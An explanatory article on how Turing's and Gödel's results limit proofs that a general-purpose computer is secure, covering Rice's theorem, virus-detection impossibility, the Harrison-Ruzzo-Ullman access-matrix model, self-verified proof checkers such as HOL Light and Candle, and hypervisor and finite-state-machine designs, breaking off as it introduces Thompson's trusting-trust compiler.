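# Gödel and Turing limits on verifying that a general-purpose computer is secure, and the hypervisor and restricted-state-machine responses

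## Turing machines, finite-state machines and what "secure" means

A general-purpose computer runs whatever program someone loads into it. Laptops, phones and servers are general-purpose computers, and so are many of the controllers in cars and power stations. The surest way for their owners to know that they are secure would be a proof, but mathematical work from the 1930s limits what such proofs can do. Alan Turing's work implies that no single procedure can settle every question about what programs will do, and Kurt Gödel's theorems concern what a formal system can prove about its own consistency. Both limits are exact, but people often draw conclusions from them that don't follow.

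In November 2016 the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico held a two-day meeting on the practical side of the problem. The meeting's abstract, *Circumventing Turing's Achilles Heel* (2016), attributes much of the computer industry's success to the fact that most of its machines are general-purpose, meaning that they can compute anything computable within the limits of their memory, time and speed. It argues that this also makes the machines dangerous to their owners, because an outsider who gains control of one can use it for anything they can devise. The participant list includes engineers and researchers from Google, Microsoft and Intel, and officials from the US standards agency NIST, the White House science office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

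Chris Wood, who organised the meeting, approached its subject through an alternate history that the Santa Fe Institute published beforehand. If computers had developed as specialised devices, each for its own task, an attacker who took one over could do only limited damage. Wood wanted to know how to get that advantage now without giving up general-purpose machines.

### Finite-state machines

A finite-state machine has a fixed, finite set of states and a table that gives the next state for each state and input. One example is the controller of a security vestibule, a small two-door room at the entrance to some banks and data centres. The controller has a button for each door and a sensor that signals when an open door has closed.

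| Current state | Outer button | Inner button | Door closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both shut | Outer open | Inner open | Both shut |
| Outer open | Outer open | Outer open | Both shut |
| Inner open | Inner open | Inner open | Both shut |

These nine entries describe everything the controller can do. A fourth state, with both doors open, is physically possible, but anyone can confirm by reading the table that no entry leads to it.

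But the machine has no memory beyond its current state, so the controller above cannot count the people who pass through. A version that counted up to a hundred would need roughly a hundred times as many rows, and no finite table could count without an upper bound.

### Turing machines and universal machines

A Turing machine is a finite-state machine with an unlimited tape, divided into squares that each hold one symbol or none. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, modelled it on a person calculating by hand, who can take in only a limited number of symbols at a glance and has a limited number of states of mind. The tape corresponds to the person's paper. At any moment the machine scans one square, and its state and the scanned symbol determine what it does next. It may print or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, and change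 state.

Turing's first example is a machine that prints 010101... forever. In state 1 it prints 0 and moves right. In state 2 it moves right again. In state 3 it prints 1 and moves right, and in state 4 it moves right and returns to state 1. The double moves leave every other square blank, and Turing reserved these blank squares for rough work.

A table like this is finite text, so a tape can hold it. Turing coded this one as a 47-digit number. The first ten digits, 3133253117, hold the first rule: in state 1 (31), on a blank square (3), print 0 (32), move right (5), go to state 2 (311), end of rule (7). Turing then constructed a universal machine, a single fixed machine that computes whatever any other machine computes, given that machine's coded table on its tape. We would now call the coded table a program. A system is Turing-complete if it can compute anything a Turing machine can, given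 enough memory and time.

Marvin Minsky published a simpler universal machine in 1967, which Johnson (2021) describes step by step in *Intrinsic Propensity for Vulnerability in Computers?*. Its tape has four regions, which hold the simulated machine's tape, its current state, the symbol it is scanning, and its table of rules. The table for a small binary counter needs four rules of seven digits each. The rule 0010110 means "in state 00, scanning 1, go to state 01, print 1, move left". In each cycle, the universal machine finds the rule that matches the current state and symbol, copies out the new state and symbol, and carries out the step.

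Johnson was interested in security, so he treated the contents of the simulated tape as data from an untrusted user and found data that would make the machine run the user's own program. Minsky's machine keeps its place by temporarily rewriting 0s and 1s as As and Bs. Johnson's input contained As and Bs from the start, together with the coded table of a different machine. The unexpected letters send the universal machine's head too far to the left in the first cycle. By the end of the second, the head has settled inside the user's data, and the machine then executes the injected table. The program in Johnson's demonstration wiped the user's input from the tape.

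Universality explains what an intruder gains by taking control of a computer, which is the ability to compute anything the hardware can, but it does not by itself explain how intruders take control. Johnson suspects that computers have an intrinsic tendency to be vulnerable, since Minsky's machine is about as simple as a computer can be and complexity can hardly be the cause. But a single machine, whose designer was not trying to make it secure, is weak evidence for a tendency, and Johnson's own first remedy is just to check that the input contains only 0s and 1s.

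### Why a laptop counts as general-purpose

No real computer has an unlimited tape, so a laptop is, strictly speaking, a finite-state machine with a very large table. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory holds about 137 billion bits in it, so the memory alone can take 2 to the power of about 137 billion arrangements, a number more than 41 billion digits long.

A laptop still counts as general-purpose because its design doesn't fix which program it runs. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) describes ordinary chips as universal machines in silicon and plastic, which their users reconfigure millions of times to perform different calculations. Adding memory lets a laptop run larger programs but doesn't change the principle on which it works. The Santa Fe organisers allowed for the difference between real computers and Turing machines by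 writing "(near) Turing complete".

If no Turing machine can compute a function, no computer we could ever build will compute it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* points out. This limit applies to the computer doing the analysis. It is a separate question whether problems about a finite machine can be undecidable, and this question is the basis of a standard objection to applying these theorems to real hardware.

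### Decidable, recognisable and the halting problem

A yes-or-no question about programs is decidable if one algorithm always halts and answers it correctly for every program. Whether a program contains more than a thousand instructions is decidable, because an algorithm can count them. A question is recognisable if some algorithm halts and answers yes on every yes-case but may run forever on a no-case. Whether a program ever halts on a given input is recognisable, because an algorithm can run the program and answer yes if it halts. If the program is still running after a year, the question remains open, because it might still halt later.

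The halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program halts on a given input, is undecidable. Suppose some algorithm H always halted and correctly reported whether any program halts on any input. A programmer could then use H to build a program q that takes the text of any program p and runs H to find out whether p halts with its own text as input. If H reports that p halts, q loops forever; if H reports that p runs forever, q halts. Given its own text as input, q would halt if and only if it does not halt, which is impossible, so H cannot exist. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument because, in a grid with every program down the side and the same programs along the top as inputs, q behaves differently from each program at the diagonal square, where that program receives its own text.

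It follows that the set of programs that run forever is not even recognisable. If some algorithm halted with a yes for exactly those programs, one could run it alongside the program being tested. Either the program would halt or the algorithm would return yes, which would decide the halting problem.

Textbooks usually credit the undecidability of the halting problem to Turing, but his paper contains neither the problem nor the standard proof, as Hamkins and Nenu (2024) show in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*. Turing intended his machines to run forever, and the word "halt" does not appear in his paper. Stephen Kleene gave the familiar argument in 1952, and Martin Davis named the problem in 1958. Turing proved that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether it will ever print a given symbol. Hamkins and Nenu regard this as nearly the same problem, since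 one can always treat printing a special symbol as the signal to halt. Turing's version is arguably more natural for security, because whether a machine will ever print a 0 and whether a system will ever enter a forbidden state are both questions about whether something happens at any point in a run.

### What "secure" means

A state or action of a system is "forbidden" if a rule, called a security policy, doesn't allow it. In the standard definition, given in Matt Bishop's lecture slides for UC Davis (2026), a policy divides a system's states into authorized and unauthorized ones, and a system is secure if it starts in an authorized state and never enters an unauthorized one.

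The word "secure" has meaning only relative to a policy. The vestibule controller is secure under the policy that both doors must never be open together. If a fire inspector required the inner button to open the inner door at any moment, the same nine entries would describe an insecure system, because the controller ignores the inner button while the outer door is open.

Lampson (1990), in *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security*, argued that nothing is secure absolutely, just as nothing is legal absolutely, because an action can be legal in Britain and illegal in the United States. A defence agency may care most about secrecy, and a commercial firm about the integrity of its assets. Even official rules may not settle what a designer has to build. When Landwehr (1981) surveyed the field in *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security*, the US Defense Department had detailed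 regulations for classified material, but most of them dated from when documents were on paper and kept in safes, and they described aims without specifying how a computer should behave.

All the security models in Landwehr's survey treat the computer as a finite set of states with a transition function, and Bishop's definition is based on the same representation. Landwehr noted that it treats transitions as instantaneous and so tends to hide leaks through timing. For instance, a program might vary the rate at which it moves data between memory and disk according to some secret, and another program could infer the secret from those variations.

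McLean (1987), in *Reasoning About Security Models*, went further and argued that no adequate definition of a secure system can rest on secure states alone. For example, a system meant to keep secret files from users without clearance might answer every request by first relabelling all its files as public. No later state would give an uncleared user access to a file marked secret, yet those users could read every file that used to be secret. A policy that also restricts actions can forbid the relabelling. The impossibility results need only the narrower, state-based definition, though. If no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary system will ever enter a forbidden state, then security under a broader definition that includes this question is no easier to decide.

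### Two directions and two responses

Wood described the contest between attackers and defenders as lopsided, because an attacker needs one weak link while a defender has to protect every element of the system all the time. The Santa Fe group discussed two ways to change this, according to *Rethinking general-purpose computing*, the institute's report of the meeting. One was formal methods, which use mathematical descriptions of hardware and software to prove that a system executes only as its designers intended. The other was executable space protection, in which the hardware restricts the use of certain areas of memory so that code an intruder has planted there will not run.

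Executable space protection does not stop return-oriented programming, which Johnson discusses. In this attack, the attacker strings together fragments of the program already in memory instead of planting new code. Gödel's and Turing's theorems directly limit formal methods, because no method of proving things about programs can succeed on every program. Both approaches leave open how to arrange a computer so that someone can analyse the parts that matter for security.

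Two kinds of architecture respond to that problem. One uses a second computer to monitor the general-purpose one and control what it can reach. This second computer may be separate hardware or a hypervisor, which is software that runs whole operating systems as guests and controls their access to memory, processor and devices. The other kind restricts critical components to finite-state functions, with tables small enough to check completely. Mayo (2012) argued for restriction in slides from Sandia National Laboratories, writing, "Make the design less general, more analyzable".

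Clive Robinson, a reader of Bruce Schneier's security blog, sketched a way to combine the two in a comment under the post *Peter Neumann Profile* (2012). His design has at least two processors, including an ordinary general-purpose core and a hypervisor that is possibly just a reduced state machine. Only the hypervisor can configure the hardware that determines which memory a program can reach, so rogue code on the main processor would have to corrupt the hypervisor as well to reach memory outside its own allotment.

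## Why no algorithm can judge the security of every system

No algorithm can correctly report, for every program, whether it is secure, because anyone who had such an algorithm could use it to solve the halting problem. If one existed, nobody would need hypervisor or restricted-state-machine architectures.

### Leaking a key after halting

Suppose a computer holds a secret key, and its security policy forbids sending the key over the network. Suppose also that some checker always halts and correctly reports, for any program, whether that program would ever send the key. To find out whether a program P halts on a given input, a programmer writes a program Q that runs P on that input inside a simulator, which discards anything P tries to send. If the simulation ends, Q sends the key.

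Suppose a checker could decide whether any program is secure. For any program P, let Q be a program that runs P and then leaks a secret key. Q leaks the key if P halts and is secure if P runs forever, so the checker's verdict on Q would settle whether P halts. Writing Q only requires wrapping standard code around the text of P, and nobody has to run it. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem for every program, which is impossible.

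The simulator matters because P might send the key itself and then run forever. Without the simulator, Q would be insecure even though P never halts, so we could not infer from the verdict on Q whether P halts.

P can be an ordinary program, such as one that tests the even numbers above 2 in turn and halts at the first that is not the sum of two primes. The corresponding Q is secure if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so the checker would have to settle that conjecture, which dates from 1742, to judge a program of a few dozen lines.

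### Rice's theorem

The argument doesn't depend on keys, and would also work if Q ended by wiping a disk. Rice (1953) proved the general result in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*. In modern terms, it covers any property of what programs compute, rather than how they are written. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

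The standard proof works like the argument about the key. Suppose that a program that runs forever and outputs nothing lacks the property, and let A be a program that has it. Let Q be a program that runs P silently and then behaves exactly like A. If P halts, Q computes whatever A computes and so has the property; if P runs forever, Q outputs nothing and lacks it. An algorithm that decided the property would therefore again decide whether P halts. If the silent program has the property instead, A is chosen to lack it, and Q has the property exactly when P runs forever.

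Rice's theorem applies only to properties of what programs compute, a condition people often leave out. Sakharov's *Rice's Theorem*, an entry in the online encyclopedia MathWorld, summarizes the theorem as saying that algorithms can decide only trivial properties of programs. But an algorithm can decide whether a program has more than a thousand instructions, and that property is not trivial in the theorem's sense. Lecture slides from Harvey Mudd College separate functional properties, which the theorem covers, from structural questions, such as whether a Turing machine ever uses more than 500 squares of tape on a given input. An algorithm can answer that question too, because a machine has a finite number of possible configurations within 500 squares, so it must eventually halt, leave those squares or repeat a configuration.

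Only some security policies concern the function a program computes. Whether a program ever outputs a key is a functional question, so Rice's theorem covers it directly. The theorem doesn't cover whether a program leaves a password in memory after using it, because two programs can compute the same function even if only one of them erases the password. The original argument still works for this policy, because Q can be written to finish by leaving a password in memory instead of sending a key.

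Using a programming language whose programs always halt does not avoid the problem. Rice showed that the theorem also holds for programs that always return an answer, and even for the primitive recursive functions, which need only loops whose length is fixed before they start. For example, a server could accept a number n, simulate P for n steps, and reply with the key if P has halted by then and with 0 if not. The server answers every request in a finite time, but whether any request can obtain the key still depends on whether P halts.

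Rice added that special methods will exist for particular functions. That qualification matters for *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, which uses Rice's theorem to argue that a complete list of vulnerabilities will not be possible. The theorem rules out an algorithm that would produce such a list for every system, but it doesn't show that nobody could complete the list for one particular system.

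### A perfect virus detector

In November 1983 Fred Cohen, then a doctoral student at the University of Southern California, built an experimental virus for a Unix computer. In each of five trials it gave him full rights over the system in under an hour, and the fastest took less than five minutes. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) defines a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a possibly altered copy of itself.

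In *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984), Cohen proved that no program can detect every virus. He supposed that some procedure D returns "true" for every virus and "false" for every other program. A program could then run D on its own text. If D returns "true", the program infects nothing. If D returns "false", it infects another file. D is wrong either way, so no such D exists. This is the diagonal argument from the halting problem, with infecting a file in place of halting.

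The program in this proof has to carry the detector inside it, which may seem contrived. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, by David Evans, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, gives a more careful proof that doesn't need such a program. Evans takes any program P and appends code that infects a file. The combined program infects the file if P halts and never reaches the infecting code if P runs forever, so a perfect detector would solve the halting problem.

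As with the key, P might already be a virus that infects files and then runs forever. Evans therefore redirects everything P writes to a shadow copy of the file system, which the computer destroys when P finishes. The altered P halts if and only if the original does, but it cannot infect any lasting file. The detector then reports a virus if and only if P halts. Any real detector must therefore give a wrong answer or no answer for some programs.

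Cohen also maintained that any particular virus can be detected by some scheme, and concluded that "no infection can exist that cannot be detected". The sample virus in the 1987 paper writes 1234567 at the start of each file it infects, so a computer could refuse to run files that begin that way. An attacker who learned of this check could change the marker to 123456, and the defender would then need a new check.

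David Chess and Steve White's *An Undetectable Computer Virus* (2000) describes a virus that no detector can catch in every form without error. The virus changes its own code as it spreads, so for any detector, one of the virus's possible forms contains that detector. Like Cohen's program, this form can run the detector on itself and then do the opposite of what the result predicts. 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024), a post on a personal blog, presents this result alongside Cohen's theorem.

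Some researchers doubt that these proofs describe real viruses. In *A framework for modelling trojans and computer virus infection*, Thimbleby, Anderson and Cairns point out that a virus infects other programs, whereas a standard Turing machine has no other program to infect. They also argue that a user's expectations matter, because a program called "dir" that doesn't list a directory deceives only someone who knows what "dir" should do. They consider the usual undetectability results too pessimistic. Their objection has some merit against formal definitions of infection, and Cohen's own definition oddly counts a compiler compiling a new version of itself as a virus. But the objection doesn't affect the argument about the key, which requires only one program and a way to send data.

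### Permissions as a Turing machine

All of these proofs place an arbitrary program inside the system being examined. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) had earlier proved a result without one in *Protection in Operating Systems*. They deliberately left general-purpose computation out of their model and studied only the rules by which users acquire and pass on permissions.

Their model represents a system's state as an access matrix, with a row for each subject, such as a user or a running process, and a column for each object, such as a file. Subjects count as objects too, so they also have columns. Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. The paper's example begins with two processes, Sam and Joe, and no files. Sam creates two files, Code and Data, and then gives Joe the right to execute Code and read Data.

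| | Sam | Joe | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sam** | | | own | own |
| **Joe** | | | execute | read |

The matrix changes only through commands, and each system has a fixed, finite set of them. A command may begin by testing whether certain rights are present in certain cells. If they all are, it carries out a fixed sequence of primitive operations, of which there are six kinds:

- enter a right into a cell
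- delete a right from a cell
- create a subject
- create an object
- destroy a subject
- destroy an object

The command that gave Joe access to Data, for example, tests whether Sam owns the file and then enters "read" into Joe's cell. Commands contain no loops or branches, and they cannot call one another. The model does not prescribe an order for them, because on a real system nobody can predict who will do what next.

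A command leaks a right if it enters the right into a cell that didn't already contain it. This counts as a leak even if the same command then deletes the right, since a real system might copy a file in the meantime. An initial matrix is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands leaks that right, and safe otherwise.

A leak in this sense need not be harmful. For example, Sam leaked "read" by sharing Data with Joe. Sam would want to know whether Joe could pass the right on to someone else. To pose this question, Sam removes from the matrix every subject trusted not to hand out the right, including Sam, and then asks whether the remaining subjects could leak it.

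Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system and every initial matrix. They showed how to build, for any Turing machine, a set of commands that makes the access matrix imitate that machine. Each tape square the machine has visited becomes a subject, and the symbol on the square becomes a right the subject has to itself. The machine's current state is another such right, held by the subject for the square being scanned. Each subject owns the next one, which keeps the squares in order, and the last subject has a right called "end".

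In the paper's example, the first four squares hold the symbols W, X, Y and Z, and the machine is in state q, scanning the second square.

| | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **s1** | W | own | | |
| **s2** | | X, q | own | |
| **s3** | | | Y | own |
| **s4** | | | | Z, end |

Suppose that when the machine is in state q and scanning X, its rule is to print Y, move left and go to state p. The corresponding command takes two subjects and tests whether the first owns the second and whether the second has the rights q and X to itself. Only s1 and s2 pass this test. The command then deletes q and X from the cell in row s2, column s2, adds Y there, and adds p to the cell in row s1, column s1. The matrix now represents a machine in state p scanning the first square, with Y on the second.

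Moves to the right work in the same way, except when the machine is scanning the rightmost square it has visited. In that case, a longer command creates a new subject to serve as the next square. The command gives the new subject a blank symbol and the machine's new state, makes the previous last subject its owner, and transfers "end" to it.

The matrix always contains exactly one right that stands for a state, so at most one command can apply at any time. Users may issue commands in any order, but the matrix can change only as the Turing machine would. The right that stands for the machine's final state leaks if and only if the machine reaches that state, and no algorithm can decide, for every machine, whether that happens.

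Designing a separate algorithm for each system does not always avoid this limit. If the same construction encodes a universal Turing machine, it yields a single system, with a fixed list of commands, for which no algorithm can decide, for every initial matrix, whether that matrix is safe. The proof requires an unlimited supply of new subjects, and the question becomes decidable if their number is bounded.

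The result is stronger in one respect than the argument about the key, because it holds even though no subject in the model runs a program. The model's simple rules for granting and revoking permissions are Turing-complete by themselves. Removing arbitrary programs from a computer is therefore not enough to make its security decidable if its access rules are this flexible.

### One operation per command

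Harrison and colleagues also found that safety is decidable if each command performs only a single primitive operation. Their proof relies on two observations. Commands can test whether a right is present but not whether it is absent, so deleting or destroying something should never help cause a leak. Also, no command can both create a subject and give it rights, so new subjects start out indistinguishable and one can replace many.

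The shortest sequence of commands that causes a leak therefore has a maximum length, and an algorithm can try every sequence up to that length. With g rights, s subjects and o objects at the start, the paper's limit is g(s + 1)(o + 1) + 1 commands. If there are four rights, two users and no files, the limit is 37, since the users count as objects.

Limiting each command to one operation is a severe restriction. Creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations, so the limit rules out a command that does both, as in the paper's model of Unix. Harrison and colleagues conceded that such systems were "not terribly realistic" and wrote that the result was no cause for celebration.

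Deciding safety can be slow even when each command performs only one operation. For any one set of such commands, an algorithm can decide safety in time that grows as a polynomial in the size of the access matrix. If the algorithm must accept any set of such commands, the problem is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. One of these is finding k people in a network of acquaintances who all know one another. This becomes a question about safety if the network is treated as an access matrix and a command enters a new right only when its k parameters all know one another. The right can then leak exactly when such a group exists.

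About thirty years later, Tripunitara and Li, two researchers at Purdue University, found a mistake in the proof of the one-operation result, which several textbooks had reproduced. *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* shows that the proof's first observation is false. Its counterexample has one subject, which starts with a right r to itself, and two commands, one that enters r and one that deletes it. Entering r at the start doesn't cause a leak, because the only cell already contains r. A leak is possible only after r is deleted, because entering r again then puts it into a cell that didn't contain it immediately beforehand, which is a leak by the 1976 definition.

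Tripunitara and Li repaired the proof, and the problem remains decidable and NP-complete. Their limits on the length of the shortest leak are looser. For the system with four rights and two users, the largest limit is 84 commands instead of 37.

They also questioned the definition, since the subject in their counterexample merely regains a right it already had. They proposed asking whether a right can end up in a cell that lacked it at the start, and argued that this was probably what Harrison and colleagues had meant. Under that definition, the original proof for one-operation systems is correct. The undecidability proof holds under both definitions, except in a trivial, easily repaired case where the Turing machine starts in its final state.

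A second mistake concerned whether a right can leak to one particular object, such as a configuration file. The 1976 paper converted this question into the general one by marking the object with a special right. Tripunitara and Li found five flaws in the conversion, one of which is that a command might destroy the object and another might recreate it, erasing the mark. They then proved in a different way that the narrower question is also undecidable. An algorithm that could answer it would settle the general question, because one could run the algorithm on every existing object and on one subject that doesn't exist yet.

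More useful decidable systems exist. According to O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, a chapter of Matt Bishop's textbook on computer security, Jones, Lipton and Snyder also in 1976 presented a system whose security an algorithm can decide in time proportional to the system's size. Later researchers varied the models to find the boundary between decidable and undecidable systems.

### Why attacks are easier to confirm than security

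These results leave open whether an algorithm could confirm that every secure system is secure, even if it ran forever on insecure ones. *Modeling Computer Insecurity* (Engle, Whalen and Bishop, 2008) shows that no algorithm can, using a model based on the universal Turing machine. In this model, whether a machine's current configuration is secure is decidable, and whether the machine is insecure is recognisable, but whether it is secure is not recognisable.

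Checking the current configuration only requires comparing it with the policy, which in an access matrix means reading the cells. A monitoring program can repeat this check while the system runs, but the check doesn't cover configurations the system has not yet reached.

To recognise an insecure system, an algorithm can try every sequence of one command, then every sequence of two, and so on, checking each resulting configuration. If the system can reach a forbidden configuration, the search will eventually find it, and anyone can check the result by replaying the sequence that led there. On a secure system the search never ends, and however long it runs, it can't rule out that a later sequence will work. Similarly, if a company hires testers to break into its system and they fail, it learns only that the attacks they tried don't work.

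A secure system may still come with evidence of its security. The nine-entry table of the vestibule controller is enough to show that both doors will never be open together. But no kind of evidence that an algorithm can check covers every secure system. If each one had such a certificate, a program could find it by generating every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and checking each string. Running this search alongside the search for an attack would decide the security of every system, which the argument about the key has already ruled out.

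Rice's 1953 paper contains the same asymmetry. Rice showed that if an algorithm can recognise a property of what programs output, and some programs lack that property, then a program that outputs nothing must lack it too. A program that outputs nothing never outputs the key, so no algorithm can recognise the property "never outputs the key". An algorithm can recognise "outputs the key at some point" by running the program and waiting for the key to appear.

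Even where safety is decidable, a proof that a system is safe probably can't always be as short as a proof that one is unsafe. In one-operation systems, a short list of commands is enough to prove that a matrix is unsafe, although finding the list may be hard. Harrison and colleagues thought it likely that no proof system could guarantee a comparably short proof for every safe matrix.

A formal proof is a certificate that an algorithm can check. If a verifier's axioms and rules never prove an insecure system secure, then some secure systems cannot be proved secure with them.

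## Why a machine cannot vouch for itself

People often cite Gödel or Turing for the claim that a computer cannot certify its own security. The claim combines two theorems with an observation about compromised machines. Turing's work implies that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it is secure. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a sufficiently strong consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency. The observation, which doesn't follow from either theorem, is that an intruder who controls a computer can make it report that nothing is wrong.

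### An outside verifier has the same limit

The argument about the secret key holds wherever the checker runs, whether on the computer being checked or on a supercomputer in another country. It also applies to two computers working together, because one Turing machine can simulate both.

The proofs often involve self-reference, but it is in the program being examined, not in the detector. In Cohen's proof about viruses, for example, a program runs the detector on its own text. The proof therefore still holds if the detector runs on another machine.

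The theorem doesn't prevent a computer from examining itself in a particular case either. A laptop can check the nine entries of the vestibule controller's table, or a proof about a program it is running. Being able to run the check doesn't settle whether anyone should believe the answer the laptop displays.

### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

Gödel's theorem is about formal systems, not computers. A formal system consists of a precise language, a set of axioms and rules for deriving further statements. The theorem applies to any system F that meets these conditions:

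- F is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation.
- An algorithm can recognise F's axioms, and so can check whether a given text is a valid proof in F.
- F can prove enough elementary facts about whole numbers, or about finite sets, to describe its own proofs.

Such a system does not prove Con(F), the statement that F is consistent. Expressing Con(F) requires defining formulas, axioms and proofs in the language of F. Paulson (2021), in *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle*, likens these definitions to a computer program many pages long.

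Gödel gave every formula a number, as Turing later did for his machines, so that statements about proofs could be written as statements about numbers. He then constructed a sentence δ for which F proves that δ holds if and only if δ has no proof in F. Suppose F proved δ. Checking a proof is a finite calculation, so F could also prove that δ has a proof. But F could derive from δ that δ has no proof, so F would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it doesn't prove δ, which means δ is true. This is the main part of the first incompleteness theorem.

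The second theorem comes from carrying out that argument inside F. The argument uses only elementary reasoning about strings of symbols, so F can prove "if F is consistent, then δ has no proof". In F, this is equivalent to "if F is consistent, then δ". If F also proved that it is consistent, it would prove δ, which a consistent F cannot do.

Most of the work is showing that F can carry out the argument. Among other things, F must prove, for every sentence of a certain simple kind, that if the sentence holds then it has a proof. Paulson's computer-checked proof of both theorems, nearly 12,400 lines long, was the first to include the second theorem. Paulson began it after a logician suggested that nobody had ever proved the second theorem rigorously, and came to sympathise with that view because most published proofs have substantial gaps.

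The theorem yields a specific program whose security F cannot prove. The program generates every proof in F, shortest first, and sends the secret key if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. It is secure if and only if F is consistent, so a proof in F that it is secure would give a proof in F that F is consistent. Another system may be able to prove the program secure. For example, standard set theory proves that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, so it proves the program secure when F is ordinary arithmetic.

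A computer can still check proofs about itself. Consistency is a property of axioms and rules, and a general-purpose computer can run a proof checker for whichever axioms its owner chooses. A proof of Con(F) in F would be poor evidence that F is consistent, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, including that it is consistent.

### A proof checker checked with itself

The theorem does matter to people who build proof checkers, since an error in a checker casts doubt on every security proof it has accepted. John Harrison (not the Harrison of the access-matrix proof) tried to rule out such errors in HOL Light, a checker for higher-order logic (HOL), in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (2006). Only HOL Light's kernel, about 400 lines of code, can create objects of type "theorem". Harrison compares this to an operating system, in which only the kernel runs in privileged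 mode.

Earlier checkers in the HOL family contained errors. At least once, a theorem prover's announced solution to an open problem turned out to come from a bug.

Gödel's theorem rules out a proof in HOL that HOL is consistent, assuming it is. Harrison proved two similar results instead:

- HOL proves that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent.
- HOL with one extra axiom about large sets proves that HOL is consistent.

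Both proofs construct a model, an interpretation in which the axioms are true and the rules lead only from truths to truths. A contradiction is false in the model, so it cannot be derived from the axioms. The proofs differ mainly in the size of the sets they need.

The axiom of infinity states that some function from individuals to individuals never gives the same result twice and leaves at least one individual out of its results. Adding 1 to the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on is such a function, but no such function exists on a finite set. Without the axiom, a model can have a single individual. That model also has two truth values, four functions from truth values to truth values, and a finite number of functions of every more complicated type. All of these fit inside an infinite set, which HOL provides.

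With the axiom, the model needs infinitely many individuals, a larger infinity of sets of individuals, a still larger infinity of sets of those sets, and so on. HOL cannot prove that any one set is large enough to hold them all. Harrison's extra axiom supplies such a set, and standard set theory proves that one exists.

Benzmüller and Kirchner (2026), in *HOL in HOL*, located the boundary more precisely with a related checker, Isabelle/HOL. They started from a basic logic without infinity and added an infinite list of sentences: "there are at least two individuals", "there are at least three individuals" and so on. Isabelle/HOL proves the resulting logic consistent without any extra axiom, because a proof of a contradiction could use only finitely many of these sentences, and any finite number of them are true in some finite model. The axiom of infinity is a single sentence with no finite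 model, and they needed a stronger theory to prove the consistency of a logic that includes it. The increase in strength is small by the standards of set theory, since one can reach the set for any given type from the natural numbers by taking the set of all subsets a finite number of times.

Harrison's result about the weakened logic was useful in practice because almost all the implementation bugs in HOL systems had involved renaming variables, and such bugs lead to contradictions with or without the axiom of infinity. For example, a function might ignore its input x and return a different variable that is also named x but has another type. If a substitution gives both variables the same type and the checker fails to rename one, the function returns its input instead.

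The verification covered a simplified model of the kernel, without the rules for introducing definitions, and assumed that the compiler, operating system and hardware work correctly. A bug in HOL Light could also have made it accept a false proof of its own correctness. Harrison thought it unlikely that a bug nobody had seen elsewhere would appear only in this proof. HOL Light could also export its proofs to Isabelle/HOL, whose different internal design makes it unlikely to have the same bugs.

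### From the logic to the machine code

Harrison wrote that proving a checker consistent requires a logic that goes beyond the checker's own. Paulson calls this potentially misleading, because it has led people to believe that nobody can verify a checker in its own logic. Whether the logic's rules are consistent is a question for logicians. Programmers need to know whether the checker's code follows those rules, and Paulson writes that "Gödel's theorems have no relevance" to that question.

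*Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic* (Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, 2016) makes a related distinction between soundness and consistency. A rule is sound if, whenever its premises hold in all models, its conclusion does too. Rules can be sound even if the axioms have no model, so proving them sound doesn't prove the system consistent, and Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out such a proof. Kumar and colleagues proved in HOL that HOL's rules are sound, including the rules for definitions. The proof needed a universe of sets, which they stated as an assumption of the theorem instead of adding an axiom to the logic.

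This work led to Candle, a clone of HOL Light with a correctness proof that extends to its machine code. *A Verified Theorem Prover for Higher-Order Logic* (Abrahamsson, 2022) describes how its developers built it with CakeML, a programming language whose compiler has a machine-checked proof that compiled programs behave like their source code. Users can write and run their own programs inside Candle, so it checks each new piece of code before running it and rejects any that could create a theorem without going through the kernel.

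The resulting guarantee, stated in *Candle* (Abrahamsson, Myreen and Kumar, 2025), is that every fact the machine code exports is valid in higher-order logic. Exporting a fact means outputting it on one special channel that the kernel controls. The guarantee cannot cover everything on the screen, because a user can tell Candle to print any text, including text that looks like a theorem. By default, the special channel prints to the same place as ordinary output, according to CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover*. Separating them requires editing a file and rebuilding the system.

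Candle's developers verified it in HOL4, another checker in the HOL family, which has no correctness proof of its own. Kumar and colleagues had suggested replaying the correctness proof in the verified checker itself, which would have come closer to self-verification than any theorem prover had at the time. But they conceded that this would not rule out unsoundness, because a broken checker might accept an incorrect proof of its own correctness.

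### A compiler that hides its own corruption

The same problem affects machines far too simple for Gödel's theorem to matter. Suppose the vestibule controller had a green lamp to signal that both doors can never be open together. Anyone can determine whether that is true by reading the nine entries in the controller's table, but an intruder who replaced the table could also wire the lamp to stay on.

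Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, gave the best-known demonstration of this problem in his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). It concerns compilers, which translate the source code that people write into the machine code that computers run. The C compiler is itself written in C, so each version translates the source code of the next.

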